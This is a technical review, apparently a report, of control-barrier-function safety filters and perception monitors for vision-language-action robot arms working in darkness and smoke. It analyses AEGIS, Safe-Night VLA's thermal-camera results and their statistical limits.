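To calculate *h*, the software surrounds the links of the arm with imaginary spheres and takes the smallest distance between any sphere and the modelled surroundings. Spheres make this easy, because the distance to a sphere is the distance to its centre minus its radius. If the closest sphere is around the forearm, has a radius of 6 cm and has its centre 11 cm from the wall, *h* is 5 cm.

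The gradient ∇*h*(*q*) gives the change in *h* for a small turn of each joint. For small steps, *h*(next) is roughly *h*(*q*) + ∇*h*(*q*) · Δ*q*. Substituting this into the CBF condition gives the first constraint. The second constraint keeps every joint within its mechanical range.

If the policy commands the gripper to move 2 cm sideways and 3 cm towards a wall 5 cm away, the filter with γ = 0.2 allows nearly all of the sideways motion but only 1 cm towards the wall. The filter also always allows the robot to stand still while *h* is positive and the joints are within their ranges.

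The command to open or close the gripper bypasses this filter, so the filter can stop the forearm from hitting the table but can't stop the gripper from closing on a person's hand.

### When the wall is nearer than the model

Suppose someone has pushed the table, so the real wall is 2 cm nearer than the modelled one. The filter still calculates a starting distance of 5 cm, although only 3 cm remain. One remedy is to subtract an error bound from *h*. With a bound of 2 cm, the calculation starts from 3 cm.

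| Step | Distance to the modelled wall | Real distance, no error bound | Real distance, 2 cm bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 cm | 3 cm | 3 cm |
| 1 | 4 cm | 2 cm | 2.4 cm |
| 2 | 3.2 cm | 1.2 cm | 1.92 cm |
| 3 | 2.56 cm | 0.56 cm | 1.54 cm |
| 4 | 2.05 cm | 0.05 cm | 1.23 cm |
| 5 | 1.64 cm | Collision | 0.98 cm |

The second column applies to the filter without an error bound. That filter satisfies its own condition at every step and would record a margin of 1.64 cm at the moment of impact.

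A larger bound protects against larger errors but restricts the arm more. With a bound of 5 cm, *h* starts at zero and the filter blocks all movement towards the wall. With 6 cm, *h* starts at −1, and the condition requires it to rise to at least −0.8. The arm then has to back away by 2 mm even if the policy commands no movement, which could be harmful if something is on the other side.

### Measured surroundings and surroundings from cameras

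The filter on the Franka arm uses a model that the researchers prepared in advance and calculates the arm's position from the joint sensors, so neither darkness nor smoke affects the result. Yu and colleagues state that the filter's guarantee holds only if the modelled shapes and the measured joint angles are correct. If someone leaves a toolbox in the workspace that is not in the model, the filter still uses the distance to the wall behind it and permits a movement straight into the toolbox. The researchers hope to add obstacles from live thermal data.

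Other filters build their geometry from camera images while the robot works. They can respond to the toolbox, but errors in perception also cause errors in their geometry. A false depth return from smoke can make the filter block a safe path, and a missing return can leave a real obstacle out of the constraint.

*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that relies on colour images alone to help a mobile robot avoid a moving person. The filter needs no depth sensor, but in the dark it would lose sight of the person at the same time as an RGB-only policy.

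A robot for dark rooms could permanently store the measured positions of the walls and table in its program and add any obstacles its sensors detect. If the cameras failed, the program would lose only the added obstacles.

### AEGIS builds its obstacle from images

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, a filter that can be attached to an existing VLA without retraining. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a colour image and names the object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. An object detector draws boxes around possible matches, and the software keeps the box with the highest confidence. It then uses depth data from two viewpoints to convert the pixels in that box into points in space.

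The software then discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest remaining cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it. Another ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The shortest distance between the two is *h*, and a quadratic program changes the policy's movement as little as possible to keep *h* positive. Solving the quadratic program takes about 0.36 ms. The researchers let *h* shrink at up to 10*h* per second, so at 20 steps a second the gripper can close about half of the remaining distance in one step.

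AEGIS was tested on SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO tasks with everyday objects placed near the target or in the arm's path. The benchmark has 1,600 simulated episodes.

| Measure | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a collision, gripper cannot rotate | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Episodes without a collision, all movements | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Task success, gripper cannot rotate | 50.9% | 68.1% |
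| Task success, all movements | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Avoiding collisions also helped the robot finish its tasks, because without the filter it often knocked over obstacles that then hid the target. The exception was the longest tasks, where, with all movements allowed, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 16.5% to 59.8% but success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions rarely seen in training, such as unusually high ones, from which the policy may not recover.

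The paper proves that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system identifies the obstacle correctly and the two ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. In the tests, 22% to 31% of episodes still included a collision. The paper attributes these collisions mainly to perception errors: the system picked the wrong object, located it inaccurately or discarded too many of its points. If the discarded 20% of points included the neck of a bottle, the ellipsoid would end below the neck. AEGIS protects only the gripper, so the forearm or elbow can still hit things.

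Perception errors probably don't explain all the collisions. English and colleagues tested a different filter on the same benchmark, taking obstacle positions directly from the simulator, and about 17% of episodes still had a collision. Their filter also has two limitations that better cameras would not remove: it covers only the gripper, and it measures the gap along the line between the centres of the gripper and the obstacle. That gap can be longer than the shortest one, so the filter can overestimate how much room is left.

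### What darkness could do to AEGIS

*VLSA* reports no test in darkness or smoke. Its real-world test used a Franka arm with two ZED stereo cameras, which are passive and therefore need light. The paper presents the results of this test in a video, with no success rates or collision rates.

A black frame could make AEGIS fail in two ways. If the system finds no obstacle, it has nothing to put into the constraint, so the policy's movement passes through unchanged. But the vision-language model is instructed to name one obstacle, preferably from a prepared list, so it may name an object that the image does not show. The detector's best box for that object may be anywhere in the image. The filter would then steer the arm around an empty part of the table, possibly towards the real obstacle.

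If the camera cannot show whether a space is free, the filter should treat that space as occupied, at least for fast movements. The published version of AEGIS has no such rule, and a simple version of the rule would stop the arm as soon as the lights went out.

### Putting the perception error into the constraint

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a filter whose safety constraint becomes stricter as the measurement becomes less certain. The filter permits a movement only if it is safe in every state that could have produced the measurement, given a known bound ε on the measurement error.

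For an arm that moves only on command, near an obstacle whose estimated distance is *h*, their condition reduces to

∇*h* · *u* + γ(*h* − ε) − ε*M*‖*u*‖ ≥ 0.

The middle term is the subtraction from the wall example. The last term matters for curved obstacles, where an error in position also changes the direction away from the obstacle. *M* measures how quickly this direction changes and is zero for a flat wall. The last term also grows with the size of the movement ‖*u*‖.

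Take a round post with a radius of 10 cm, for which *M* is 0.1 per cm. The gripper is 5 cm away, γ is 0.2 and ε is 2 cm. A movement of *s* cm straight towards the post has to satisfy

−*s* + 0.2 × (5 − 2) − 2 × 0.1 × *s* ≥ 0,

so *s* can be at most 0.5 cm. The limit would be 0.6 cm for a flat wall with the same error, and 1 cm without any allowance for error.

The method also gives a largest tolerable error. If the gripper is 5 cm from the post and ε reaches the post's radius of 10 cm, no movement is certain to lead away from the post, and the condition has no solution. An engineer can use this limit to decide in advance how accurate a sensor has to be.

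Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway that had to keep its balance. A model trained on 800 labelled images estimated its position and tilt from a virtual camera. With an ordinary CBF filter, the Segway left its safe set. With the robust filter and an assumed error of at most 0.2, it stayed inside, even though the largest actual error was slightly higher, at 0.201. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) describes a later test of the approach on a real Segway with a stereo camera.

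Darkness breaks two assumptions behind the guarantee. The first is that every state produces a different image, so that the image determines the state. In complete darkness, every state produces the same black frame. The second is that the error bound is valid. The paper's model of the error depends on how many training images were taken near the robot's position. Switching off the lamp doesn't change that number, so the calculated bound would stay small while the real error grew.

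### Bounds from past errors

Conformal prediction is a way to obtain an error bound from data, without a theory of how the errors arise. The engineer runs the perception system on calibration scenes in which the true positions are known, and sorts the errors by size. With *n* scenes and a permitted failure rate *p*, the bound is the error with rank

(*n* + 1)(1 − *p*),

rounded up. With 99 scenes and a failure rate of 10%, this is the 90th smallest error. If it is 2 cm, the error in a new scene will be at most 2 cm with a probability of at least 90%, as long as the new scene comes from the same conditions as the calibration scenes.

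*Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) applies this to mobile robots by enlarging the ellipsoid around each detected obstacle until it contains the whole obstacle with the chosen probability. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) uses the bound to tighten *h* inside a quadratic program, and calibrates that bound separately for groups of situations with different risks.

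Smoke can violate the requirement that conditions stay the same as during calibration. If calibration in clear air gave a bound of 2 cm, but covering 90% of errors in smoke takes a bound of 8 cm, the filter still subtracts only 2 cm. The promised 90% then no longer applies, and the calculation gives no sign of this. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) describes using one bound for every environment and noise level as the standard approach. A single bound makes the robot too cautious in clear air or not cautious enough in smoke.

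Calibrating in smoke is the obvious solution, but it takes a lot of data. Bounding the failure rate at 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration scenes, and the obstacles' true positions are hard to measure in smoke. Even then, the bound covers only errors in the position and shape of detected obstacles, because a missed obstacle has no ellipsoid to enlarge.

Some methods relax the requirement. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, describes robust versions for cases where conditions change, such as a move from simulation to reality, but someone has to specify in advance how large the change may be. *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) instead adjusts the bound while the robot runs, to allow for unknown disturbances to its motion. A robot can check a prediction of its own motion by measuring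 where it is a moment later, but it can't check a prediction about an obstacle this way while the obstacle stays hidden in smoke.

### Safe movements towards the wrong target

A filter checks whether a movement meets its constraints, not whether it serves the task. If the arm reaches left for a cup that is on the right side of a dark table, the movement stays inside the safe set as long as the left side is clear. The filter also lets the robot pick up the cold bottle instead of the hot one or put a chemical on the wrong shelf.

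Filters also have to exempt the object the robot should grasp, or the gripper could never touch it. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) finds this object from the policy's attention, the internal weights that link its output to parts of the image. At every step, the method removes the attended object from the list of obstacles. This is convenient in good light, but in the dark the attention may settle on the wrong object. If it settled on a person's hand, the filter would stop protecting the hand just as the robot reached for it.

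The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes using a fast geometric filter to check every movement and a slower language model to check rules about meaning. A student project at Carnegie Mellon University aims to translate instructions such as "don't move the glass over the laptop" into constraints on positions. The language model and the translated constraints could both catch errors that a purely geometric filter misses, but the robot still has to find the glass and the laptop in its images.

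### Blocked commands and programs without a solution

When a filter blocks a movement, the policy usually receives almost the same image and joint angles as before, so it is likely to output the same movement again. Yu and colleagues saw this with the bottles and with an object buried in a box. The gripper came too close to a boundary, the filter stopped it, and the policy kept outputting downward movements instead of lifting the gripper and trying again. The arm did no damage but did not finish the task.

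Proposed remedies are to signal to the policy that the filter has intervened, move the arm back along its recent safe positions, or add demonstrations of retries. Moving back is the most appealing option in darkness because it needs no new image, but it is safe only if nobody has entered the space since the arm left it.

A more serious problem arises when no movement satisfies all the constraints. If the obstacles are fixed and *h* is positive, the arm can always satisfy them by standing still. But suppose the gripper is 5 cm from an obstacle on each side, and the smoke thickens, so the software raises its error bound from 2 cm to 6 cm. On both sides, the distance minus the error bound drops from 3 cm to −1 cm, and the filter requires the gripper to move away from both obstacles at once.

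Engineers often add a slack variable δ to keep such a program solvable. Dean and colleagues describe a version that weakens the right-hand side of the constraint by δ and adds a large penalty *p*δ² to the quantity being minimised, so the solver breaks the constraint as little as it can. The program then always has a solution, but the safety guarantee no longer strictly holds, so a robot that uses slack should record when δ is above zero. In the example, holding still would be better than compromising between two uncertain obstacles.

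### People and other moving obstacles

A person can reduce *h* even when the arm is still. Suppose a hand is 20 cm from the arm and approaching at 1 m/s, the filter updates 20 times a second, and γ is 0.2. The hand moves 5 cm between updates. A filter that treats the hand as stationary lets the arm advance by 4 cm, which leaves 11 cm after the hand has moved its 5 cm. A filter that includes the hand's speed has to keep at least 16 cm, so it makes the arm retreat by 1 cm.

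At a distance of 10 cm, the arm would have to retreat 3 cm in a twentieth of a second, a speed of 0.6 m/s. If it cannot move that fast, the program has no solution. The filter therefore needs to detect the hand early, but darkness and smoke prevent this if the filter relies on cameras.

*Your Model Already Knows* includes a test with a moving obstacle, in which the filter locates every object again at each step. The researchers had the obstacle cross the scene in 1.5 seconds so that the arm could move faster than it, but a person's hand might move faster than the arm.

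Predicting an obstacle's motion gives the arm more time to react. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a study of a mobile robot that balances on a ball, fits a constant speed and direction to the obstacle's recent positions. Because people turn and change speed, it enlarges the predicted obstacle by a conformal bound at each future step. The prediction still depends on recent sightings of the obstacle.

Protecting only the gripper is also inadequate near people, who can just as easily walk into the robot's elbow. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) and *VLPSA* (2026) protect more of the arm when a learned policy controls it.

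### Constraints inside the sampler

AEGIS and the filter on the Franka arm correct a movement after the policy has produced it. This makes them easy to add to any policy, but a filter that checks one step at a time can leave the arm stuck. If a vase stands between the gripper and a cup, the filter may let the arm move straight towards the vase and then stop the arm in front of it, because every small step towards the cup would also bring the gripper closer to the vase.

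*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) puts the constraints inside the sampler. It plans a whole path by diffusion. At each stage, a quadratic program finds the change closest to the planner's own that also satisfies a control barrier function (CBF) condition at every point of the path. The path begins as noise, so it usually breaks the constraints at first, and the condition pushes it into the safe set before the last stage.

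Enforcing the constraints from the start can trap part of a path against an obstacle, because that part can no longer pass through the obstacle to the better side. Two variants avoid this by loosening the constraints while the path is still noisy and tightening them towards the end.

In a simulated manipulation test, SafeDiffuser kept its plans within their limits and earned an average reward of 0.93, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary planner. But in a maze, the score fell from 1.02 to about 0.8. The manipulation test restricted the joints and included no obstacles that a camera had to find. Xiao and colleagues note that their method needs constraints written as smooth mathematical functions, which may be unknown in a real task. Each stage took 0.088 seconds, so a plan with 1,000 stages, as in their manipulation example, would take about a minute and a half.

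Newer policies need far fewer stages. English and colleagues apply the same idea to π0.5, which uses ten. At each stage, they calculate where the unfinished action chunk would take the gripper over the next ten movements. If the gripper would come too close to an obstacle, they make the smallest correction that prevents this. They then return the corrected chunk to the policy, which can adapt the rest of the movement to it. In the vase example, the arm could start curving around the vase early.

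English and colleagues report 82.8% collision-free episodes and 81.6% task success on SafeLIBERO, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. Their method used exact obstacle positions from the simulator. The AEGIS figures are identical to those in *VLSA*, where the system had to locate the obstacles in images. If English and colleagues copied those figures, part of the improvement could come from better information about the obstacles.

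In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) combine constraints in the sampler with a second planner that accounts for the robot's dynamics and refines the path at each stage. They tested the method on a simulated Franka arm with fixed and moving obstacles, and also ran an experiment on a real arm.

Moving the constraints into the sampler does not make them more accurate. If the model puts the vase in the wrong place, the policy plans a smooth path around that place. The arm may also carry out a chunk for a second or so after the sampler has checked it, and a person's hand can enter the workspace during that time. A filter after the sampler can check each movement against the latest sensor data, so there is good reason to use both the constraints and the filter when a robot works near people.

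## A test of thermal sensing combined with a safety filter

A thermal camera can help a robot find an object in the dark, and a safety filter can stop a bad movement, but neither can replace the other. Yu and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich combined the two in Safe-Night VLA, the system used in the bottle experiment described at the start. They published the paper in March 2026 and revised it in October. They tested every combination of four sensor sets and two light levels, with the filter on and off.

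### One trained part and three kinds of image

Safe-Night VLA builds on Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5, freezing its backbone (the vision encoder and the language model) and training only the action head. This preserves what the backbone learned from huge amounts of pictures and text. But the encoder has to process thermal images with features it learned from ordinary photographs.

The full system receives colour, thermal and depth images. The thermal camera's standard settings turn temperatures into colours, which the researchers did not extensively calibrate to match exact temperatures.

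During training, they strongly distorted the brightness and colours of the colour view but left the thermal and depth views unchanged. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes this as a way to make the policy rely less on appearance. If the colour view is often distorted and the other two never are, the action head can lower its training error by using the other two wherever they contain the same information.

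Yu and colleagues trained four versions: one with colour only, one with colour and depth, one with colour and thermal, and one with all three. They replaced any missing view with zeros in both training and testing, so the comparison shows how well a policy can learn to work without a sensor, but not how it would perform if a sensor it had learned to depend on failed during a task. Performance could be worse in that case.

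### Three tasks that colour images cannot solve

In the bottle task, the instruction specified either the hot bottle or the cold one. For the tests, the researchers added an upright heated object that was absent from the demonstrations, so a policy that simply went to the warmest thing in view could fail. The filter kept the arm clear of this object and the tabletop.

For the second task, the researchers buried a chicken wing at about 50 °C under half a centimetre of crystal cat litter. The arm carried a 3D-printed scoop, and the instruction was "Dig up the buried hot object". Heat spreads through the litter and leaves a warm patch on the surface, which a thermal camera can detect. A trial succeeded if the arm uncovered the wing, even if the wing did not end up in the scoop. The safety filter protected the walls of the litter box.

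The third task, "Touch the box", used a mirror. The demonstrations contained one or two real boxes and no mirrors. In a colour image, one box and its reflection look much like two boxes, but an ordinary mirror doesn't reflect the box's thermal radiation, so the thermal image shows only one.

In this last test, the researchers scored only the first movement the policy predicted, so the arm did not have to touch anything. That movement had to match the one that led to the real box in the demonstrations, either 20 cm forward or 20 cm downward. They did this because an arm that keeps receiving new images might correct a wrong first choice and so hide it.

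### Results by sensor, light and filter

The first table gives success rates over 50 trials for each combination.

| Task | Light | Filter | Colour only | Colour and depth | Colour and thermal | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | Normal | Off | 32% | 24% | 78% | 72% |
| Bottle | Normal | On | 42% | 38% | 86% | 82% |
| Bottle | Dim | Off | 0% | 10% | 10% | 56% |
| Bottle | Dim | On | 0% | 12% | 22% | 64% |
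| Buried object | Normal | Off | 14% | 24% | 60% | 74% |
| Buried object | Normal | On | 16% | 24% | 66% | 78% |
| Buried object | Dim | Off | 0% | 0% | 42% | 68% |
| Buried object | Dim | On | 0% | 2% | 48% | 72% |

The second gives the number of correct predictions out of 20 in the box task, with a single real box and with a box and a mirror.

| Test | Light | Filter | Colour only | Colour and depth | Colour and thermal | All three |
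|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single box | Normal | Off | 13 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Single box | Normal | On | 19 | 17 | 20 | 17 |
| Single box | Dim | Off | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Single box | Dim | On | 9 | 9 | 17 | 18 |
| Mirror | Normal | Off | 2 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Mirror | Normal | On | 12 | 11 | 19 | 15 |
| Mirror | Dim | Off | 3 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Mirror | Dim | On | 13 | 11 | 15 | 17 |

### Thermal and depth together

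In dim light without the filter, adding either depth or thermal images to the colour view raised success in the bottle task from 0% to 10%. Adding both raised it to 56%. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that the thermal image shows which bottle is the right one and the depth image helps the arm move accurately.

The policy with colour and thermal images fits this explanation. Its success rate fell from 78% to 10% when the colour image went dark, although the thermal image had not changed. If the hot bottle was the target in half the trials, the arm picked it up in at most 5 of those 25, even though it stood out in the thermal image. The policy evidently relied on the colour image to guide the gripper, and disturbing that image during training did not remove this dependence. A single thermal image does not directly give distances, which may be why adding depth helped so much.

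The results for the policy with colour and depth images are harder to explain. If depth were enough to guide the gripper, the arm should have reached one of the bottles in most trials and the correct one in about half. It succeeded in 10% of trials, and in only 24% in normal light. A policy that cannot distinguish the bottles may aim at one in one action chunk and at the other in the next, so missing temperature information could disrupt the arm's movement as well as the choice of bottle.

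Digging depended less on depth than gripping did. In dim light, the policy with colour and thermal images still uncovered the wing in 42% of trials without the filter. A scoop can dislodge the wing even if it slightly misses the centre of the warm patch, while a gripper has to close around a bottle.

### The cold bottle

The cold bottle caused many of the remaining difficulties in dim light. At about 20 °C, it could be almost as warm as the room, so thermal crossover left it with little contrast in the thermal image. The colour image still showed its position in good light, but in dim light the policy had to find it from a faint thermal outline and the depth image.

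The success rates combine trials with both bottles, so they don't show whether the system did much better with one than the other. Suppose each bottle was the target in 25 of the 50 trials. The full system succeeded in 28 trials (56%), which could be all 25 with the hot bottle and only 3 with the cold one. Such a robot would be nearly useless for fetching cold objects, though still useful for removing hot ones.

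Yu and colleagues suggest comparing each temperature with the room's, strengthening local contrast, subtracting the background and combining several thermal frames. None of these steps can restore contrast that has vanished completely.

### What the policy's attention shows

The researchers also examined which parts of the image influenced the policy in ten episodes with the instruction "pick hot water". They combined a map of the areas that most affected the vision encoder's output with a map of the image tokens the action head drew on, then compared the combined maps with and without the thermal input.

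| Measure | With thermal input | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attention on the hot object | 53.5% | 16.8% |
| Normalised entropy | 0.052 | 0.228 |
| Correlation with thermal brightness | +0.081 | −0.064 |

Normalised entropy is 0 if all the attention falls on one point and 1 if it is spread evenly. Both values are near 0, so without thermal input the attention was probably concentrated on a few wrong places rather than scattered over the whole picture.

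The increase from 16.8% to 53.5% is the clearest evidence that the thermal image directed the policy towards the hot bottle, but the correlation is weak in both cases and there were only ten episodes. This kind of map also cannot show that the highlighted area caused the movement. A more direct test would be to move the heat to another object and record where the arm goes.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the frozen encoder's tendency to pick out conspicuous things in photographs carries over to coloured thermal images, but they do not claim that the model understands heat. The transfer may be limited to simple cues such as a bright patch. In *Failure Modes of Vision-Language Models for Human Activity Understanding in Thermal HRI*, Hu and Chen (2026) tested seven vision-language models on thermal recordings of people. The models got the order and timing of events wrong and described people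 interacting with objects when they had not. Simple processing of the thermal images helped only some models, and only a little. An encoder that can find a hot bottle may therefore still misinterpret a person reaching for it.

### Small gains from the filter in the physical tasks

In the bottle and digging tasks, the filter raised success in 13 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in none. The average gain was 8 percentage points with the bottles and 3 with the buried wing. Any one of these gains could be due to chance. The rise from 56% to 64%, for example, is a difference of four trials. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that reliably distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 trials per policy, and the same kind of calculation gives nearly 600 for 56% and 64%. But 13 rises and no falls would be very unlikely if the filter made no difference.

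Yu and colleagues attribute the gain with the bottles to fewer conflicts with the tabletop and the heated object. The filter can let the arm slide past an obstacle instead of hitting it, and then continue to the bottle. The AEGIS filter also raised success in simulated tests. Hu and colleagues note that a collision did not end the episode in those tests, so the gain cannot have come simply from avoiding an automatic failure.

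The benefit disappears if the policy keeps repeating a blocked movement, as it often did near the table and the edge of the litter box. The success rates also do not show how many collisions the filter prevented.

### Backward movements in the box task

The filter had its largest effect in the box task, where it intercepted the backward movements towards the modelled wall 5 cm behind the gripper. An engineer would have had no reason to expect these movements from the demonstrations, so a test limited to the demonstrated directions could have missed them.

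With the filter on, the full system's score against the mirror in dim light rose from 5 to 17 out of 20. This rise is hard to explain because Yu and colleagues state that any prediction that would break the wall constraint counts as a failure, even if the filter intercepts it. If they applied that rule literally, the filter could never turn a failure into a success.

The most likely explanation is that the filter corrected some movements without stopping them completely. Suppose the policy predicts a movement of 20 cm down and 8 cm back. Without the filter, the robot would hit the wall and fail. The quadratic program can keep the downward movement and cut the backward movement to about a centimetre, which leaves an almost perfect movement towards the near box. The failure rule would then apply only to predictions that the filter stopped completely. This fits the researchers' remark that a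 policy with the right target could still produce "geometrically unsafe motions under the added wall constraint", but they do not explain the conflict between the rule and the results.

Such a correction would also favour the near box, because removing the backward part of a movement can leave a downward reach towards it. If the real box was usually the near one, the filter could raise the score of a policy that had not located the real box.

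### A policy that cannot see also improves

The RGB-only policy's results show how little the filtered mirror score depends on perception. With the filter on, the policy chose correctly 12 times out of 20 in normal light and 13 times in dim light. The normal-light score is about what its training should produce, because the policy takes the reflection for a second box, and in demonstrations with two boxes the operator touched each equally often. In dim light, the policy probably could not make out either box, yet it scored almost the same.

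The single-box test helps separate the effect of the thermal and depth images from that of the safety filter. The RGB-only policy fell from 19 correct predictions in normal light to 9 in dim light, while the full system scored 17 in normal light and 18 in dim light. A filter that only removed backward motion would not give the full system such an advantage, so the thermal and depth images must have helped it choose the right direction.

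Without the filter, the full system rejected the mirror only 4 times in normal light, compared with 12 times for the policy with colour and thermal images. The depth images may have made the result worse. A mirror also reflects the near-infrared light that many depth cameras use, so the depth image can contain a false box behind the glass. The full system's unfiltered scores of 4 and 5 out of 20 do not support the claim in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that the added sensors and the training method made the system more robust against visual deception.

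### How much 20 trials can show

A count out of 20 leaves a wide range of possible success rates. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) uses the Wilson interval for its own robot trials. For a success rate *p* in *n* trials, the 95% interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 17 successes in 20 trials, *p* is 0.85 and the interval runs from 64% to 95%. The table applies the formula to the most important results.

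| Test | Light | Policy | Filter | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Dim | All three | Off | 5/20 | 11% to 47% |
| Mirror | Dim | All three | On | 17/20 | 64% to 95% |
| Mirror | Dim | Colour only | On | 13/20 | 43% to 82% |
| Mirror | Normal | Colour only | On | 12/20 | 39% to 78% |
| Single box | Dim | All three | On | 18/20 | 70% to 97% |
| Single box | Dim | Colour only | On | 9/20 | 26% to 66% |

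If the filter had no effect on the score, a difference as large as the rise from 5 to 17 would occur in only about one in 3,000 such comparisons. The full system's 17 to 13 lead over the RGB-only policy in the mirror test is much weaker evidence, because two equally good policies would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of comparisons. The lead of 18 to 9 with a single box would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

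These calculations assume that the trials are independent. *Physical AI* points out that robot trials often share a setup, an operator or a session. If the boxes stayed in one place for many trials, 20 predictions would contain less information than 20 independent ones, and the intervals would be too narrow.

### Filters can also ruin a policy

A filter does not always raise success. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), also from Munich, added an object that moved across the table to three simulated manipulation tasks. A diffusion policy succeeded in 91% of trials on average without protection, but in only 4% with a control barrier function (CBF) filter. The filter pushed the arm off its intended path into positions that the demonstrations did not cover, and the policy could not recover.

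The paper's method, PACS, slows or stops the arm along the path the policy has chosen. It first turns the whole action chunk into a smooth path, then checks up to a thousand times a second whether the arm could still stop safely, given every place the moving object might reach in the meantime. The policy receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm does not give it unfamiliar inputs. PACS averaged 69% success when it allowed no contact with a moving arm and 72% when it allowed gentle contact.

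The obstacles probably explain the difference from Safe-Night VLA. A moving object can repeatedly force the arm away from a good path. The wall behind the Franka arm was fixed, and no demonstrated movement led towards it, so the filter intervened there mainly when the policy was already wrong. The box task also ended after one prediction, so the score would not have shown whether the correction left the arm in a position from which the policy could not continue.

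PACS would not necessarily do better in the dark, because it needs to measure the positions of moving objects with a known limit on the error. Braking also cannot turn a backward movement into a correct one, so in the box task it might have prevented the collision without raising the score.

### Perfect thermal and depth images

Yu and colleagues darkened only the colour image, in software, so the thermal and depth images were unaffected. That is realistic for the thermal camera, and for the depth camera if it projects its own infrared light. The darkened colour images lacked the extra noise and blur of images taken in a real dark room.

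The experiment did not include smoke, which could be much harder for this system because smoke also degrades depth images. In the dim bottle task, the policy without depth succeeded in only 10% of trials. The full system might do even worse if its depth images became unreliable, because it had learned only from good ones.

The filter had equally favourable conditions, because its model already contained the obstacles, including the heated object that was new to the policy. The results therefore do not show how well the system would avoid an obstacle that its sensors first had to detect in the dark.

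Yu and colleagues hope to use live thermal data, which could add a person's warm hand to the filter's constraints. The distance to the hand would have to come from another sensor or a second thermal camera. With the current depth camera, smoke could cause the filter to place the hand incorrectly or leave it out altogether.

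## Detecting degraded perception and stopping

A safety filter checks where the arm is about to go, but not whether the policy's images still show the scene. A separate program called a monitor checks this by calculating a score at every step and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The robot can then slow down, stop or call for help. Monitors detect erratic behaviour fairly well, but they less reliably detect when a policy can no longer detect an object and moves the arm smoothly to where the object usually is.

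### Measuring the images

The simplest monitor measures the image's brightness, contrast, sharpness and share of pixels clipped to black. It needs no training and can easily detect a black frame. But automatic exposure can hide a loss of light, as it did in Cowling's test, so the monitor should also read the camera's exposure time and gain. To detect smoke, it needs to check contrast, because smoky images are often bright.

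Averages over the whole image miss small gaps. Suppose a wisp of smoke covers 4% of the image, including a person's hand, and makes the pixels there 50 levels brighter. The average brightness rises by only

0.04 × 50 = 2 levels,

which a passing shadow could also cause. Checking the image in small tiles would make the wisp easier to find, but a tile that shows a plain white tabletop also has low contrast.

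### Distance from the training data

Other monitors compare the policy's internal features with those from its training data. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance *D*:

*D*² = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ).

Here *z* is the current features, μ their average in the training data and Σ their covariance, which describes how much they normally vary. If a single feature averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 11 gives a distance of 3. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) applies this measure to the last layer of a VLA.

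Random network distillation learns a similar score. Engineers freeze a network with random parameters and train a second network to reproduce its outputs on familiar data. The score is the difference between the two networks' outputs, which is larger on unfamiliar data.

A policy may handle an unfamiliar image well, such as one showing a towel of a new colour, and still act unsafely on a familiar one. If a shadow hides a hand but leaves the rest of the table visible, the image may resemble the demonstrations more closely than a clear picture of the hand would, because the demonstrations contained no hands. A restoration network that draws a missing cup in its usual place could also make the image look familiar. If developers train the policy on darkened images, dark frames become familiar too, and the out-of-distribution score may stay low even when the policy can't find anything in them.

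Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, found that their learned failure-detection scores sometimes depended more on simple measurements, such as whether the gripper was open, than on visual features. Such a score might hardly change when the lights go out.

### Disagreement between sampled actions

A policy that samples its movements can produce several for the same image, and the monitor can measure how much they differ. For the cup that stood 10 cm to the left in 70% of demonstrations and 10 cm to the right in the rest, the samples should all end near the cup when it is visible. In the dark, if they follow the demonstrations, they split 70:30 between left and right, with a standard deviation of about 9 cm, which is easy to detect.

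But if the cup stood on the left in 95% of demonstrations, the chance that ten samples all go left is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

In most cases, then, the monitor would measure perfect agreement even though the policy cannot locate the cup. If the action head always gives the same output for the same input, as OpenVLA-OFT's does, there is never any disagreement to detect.

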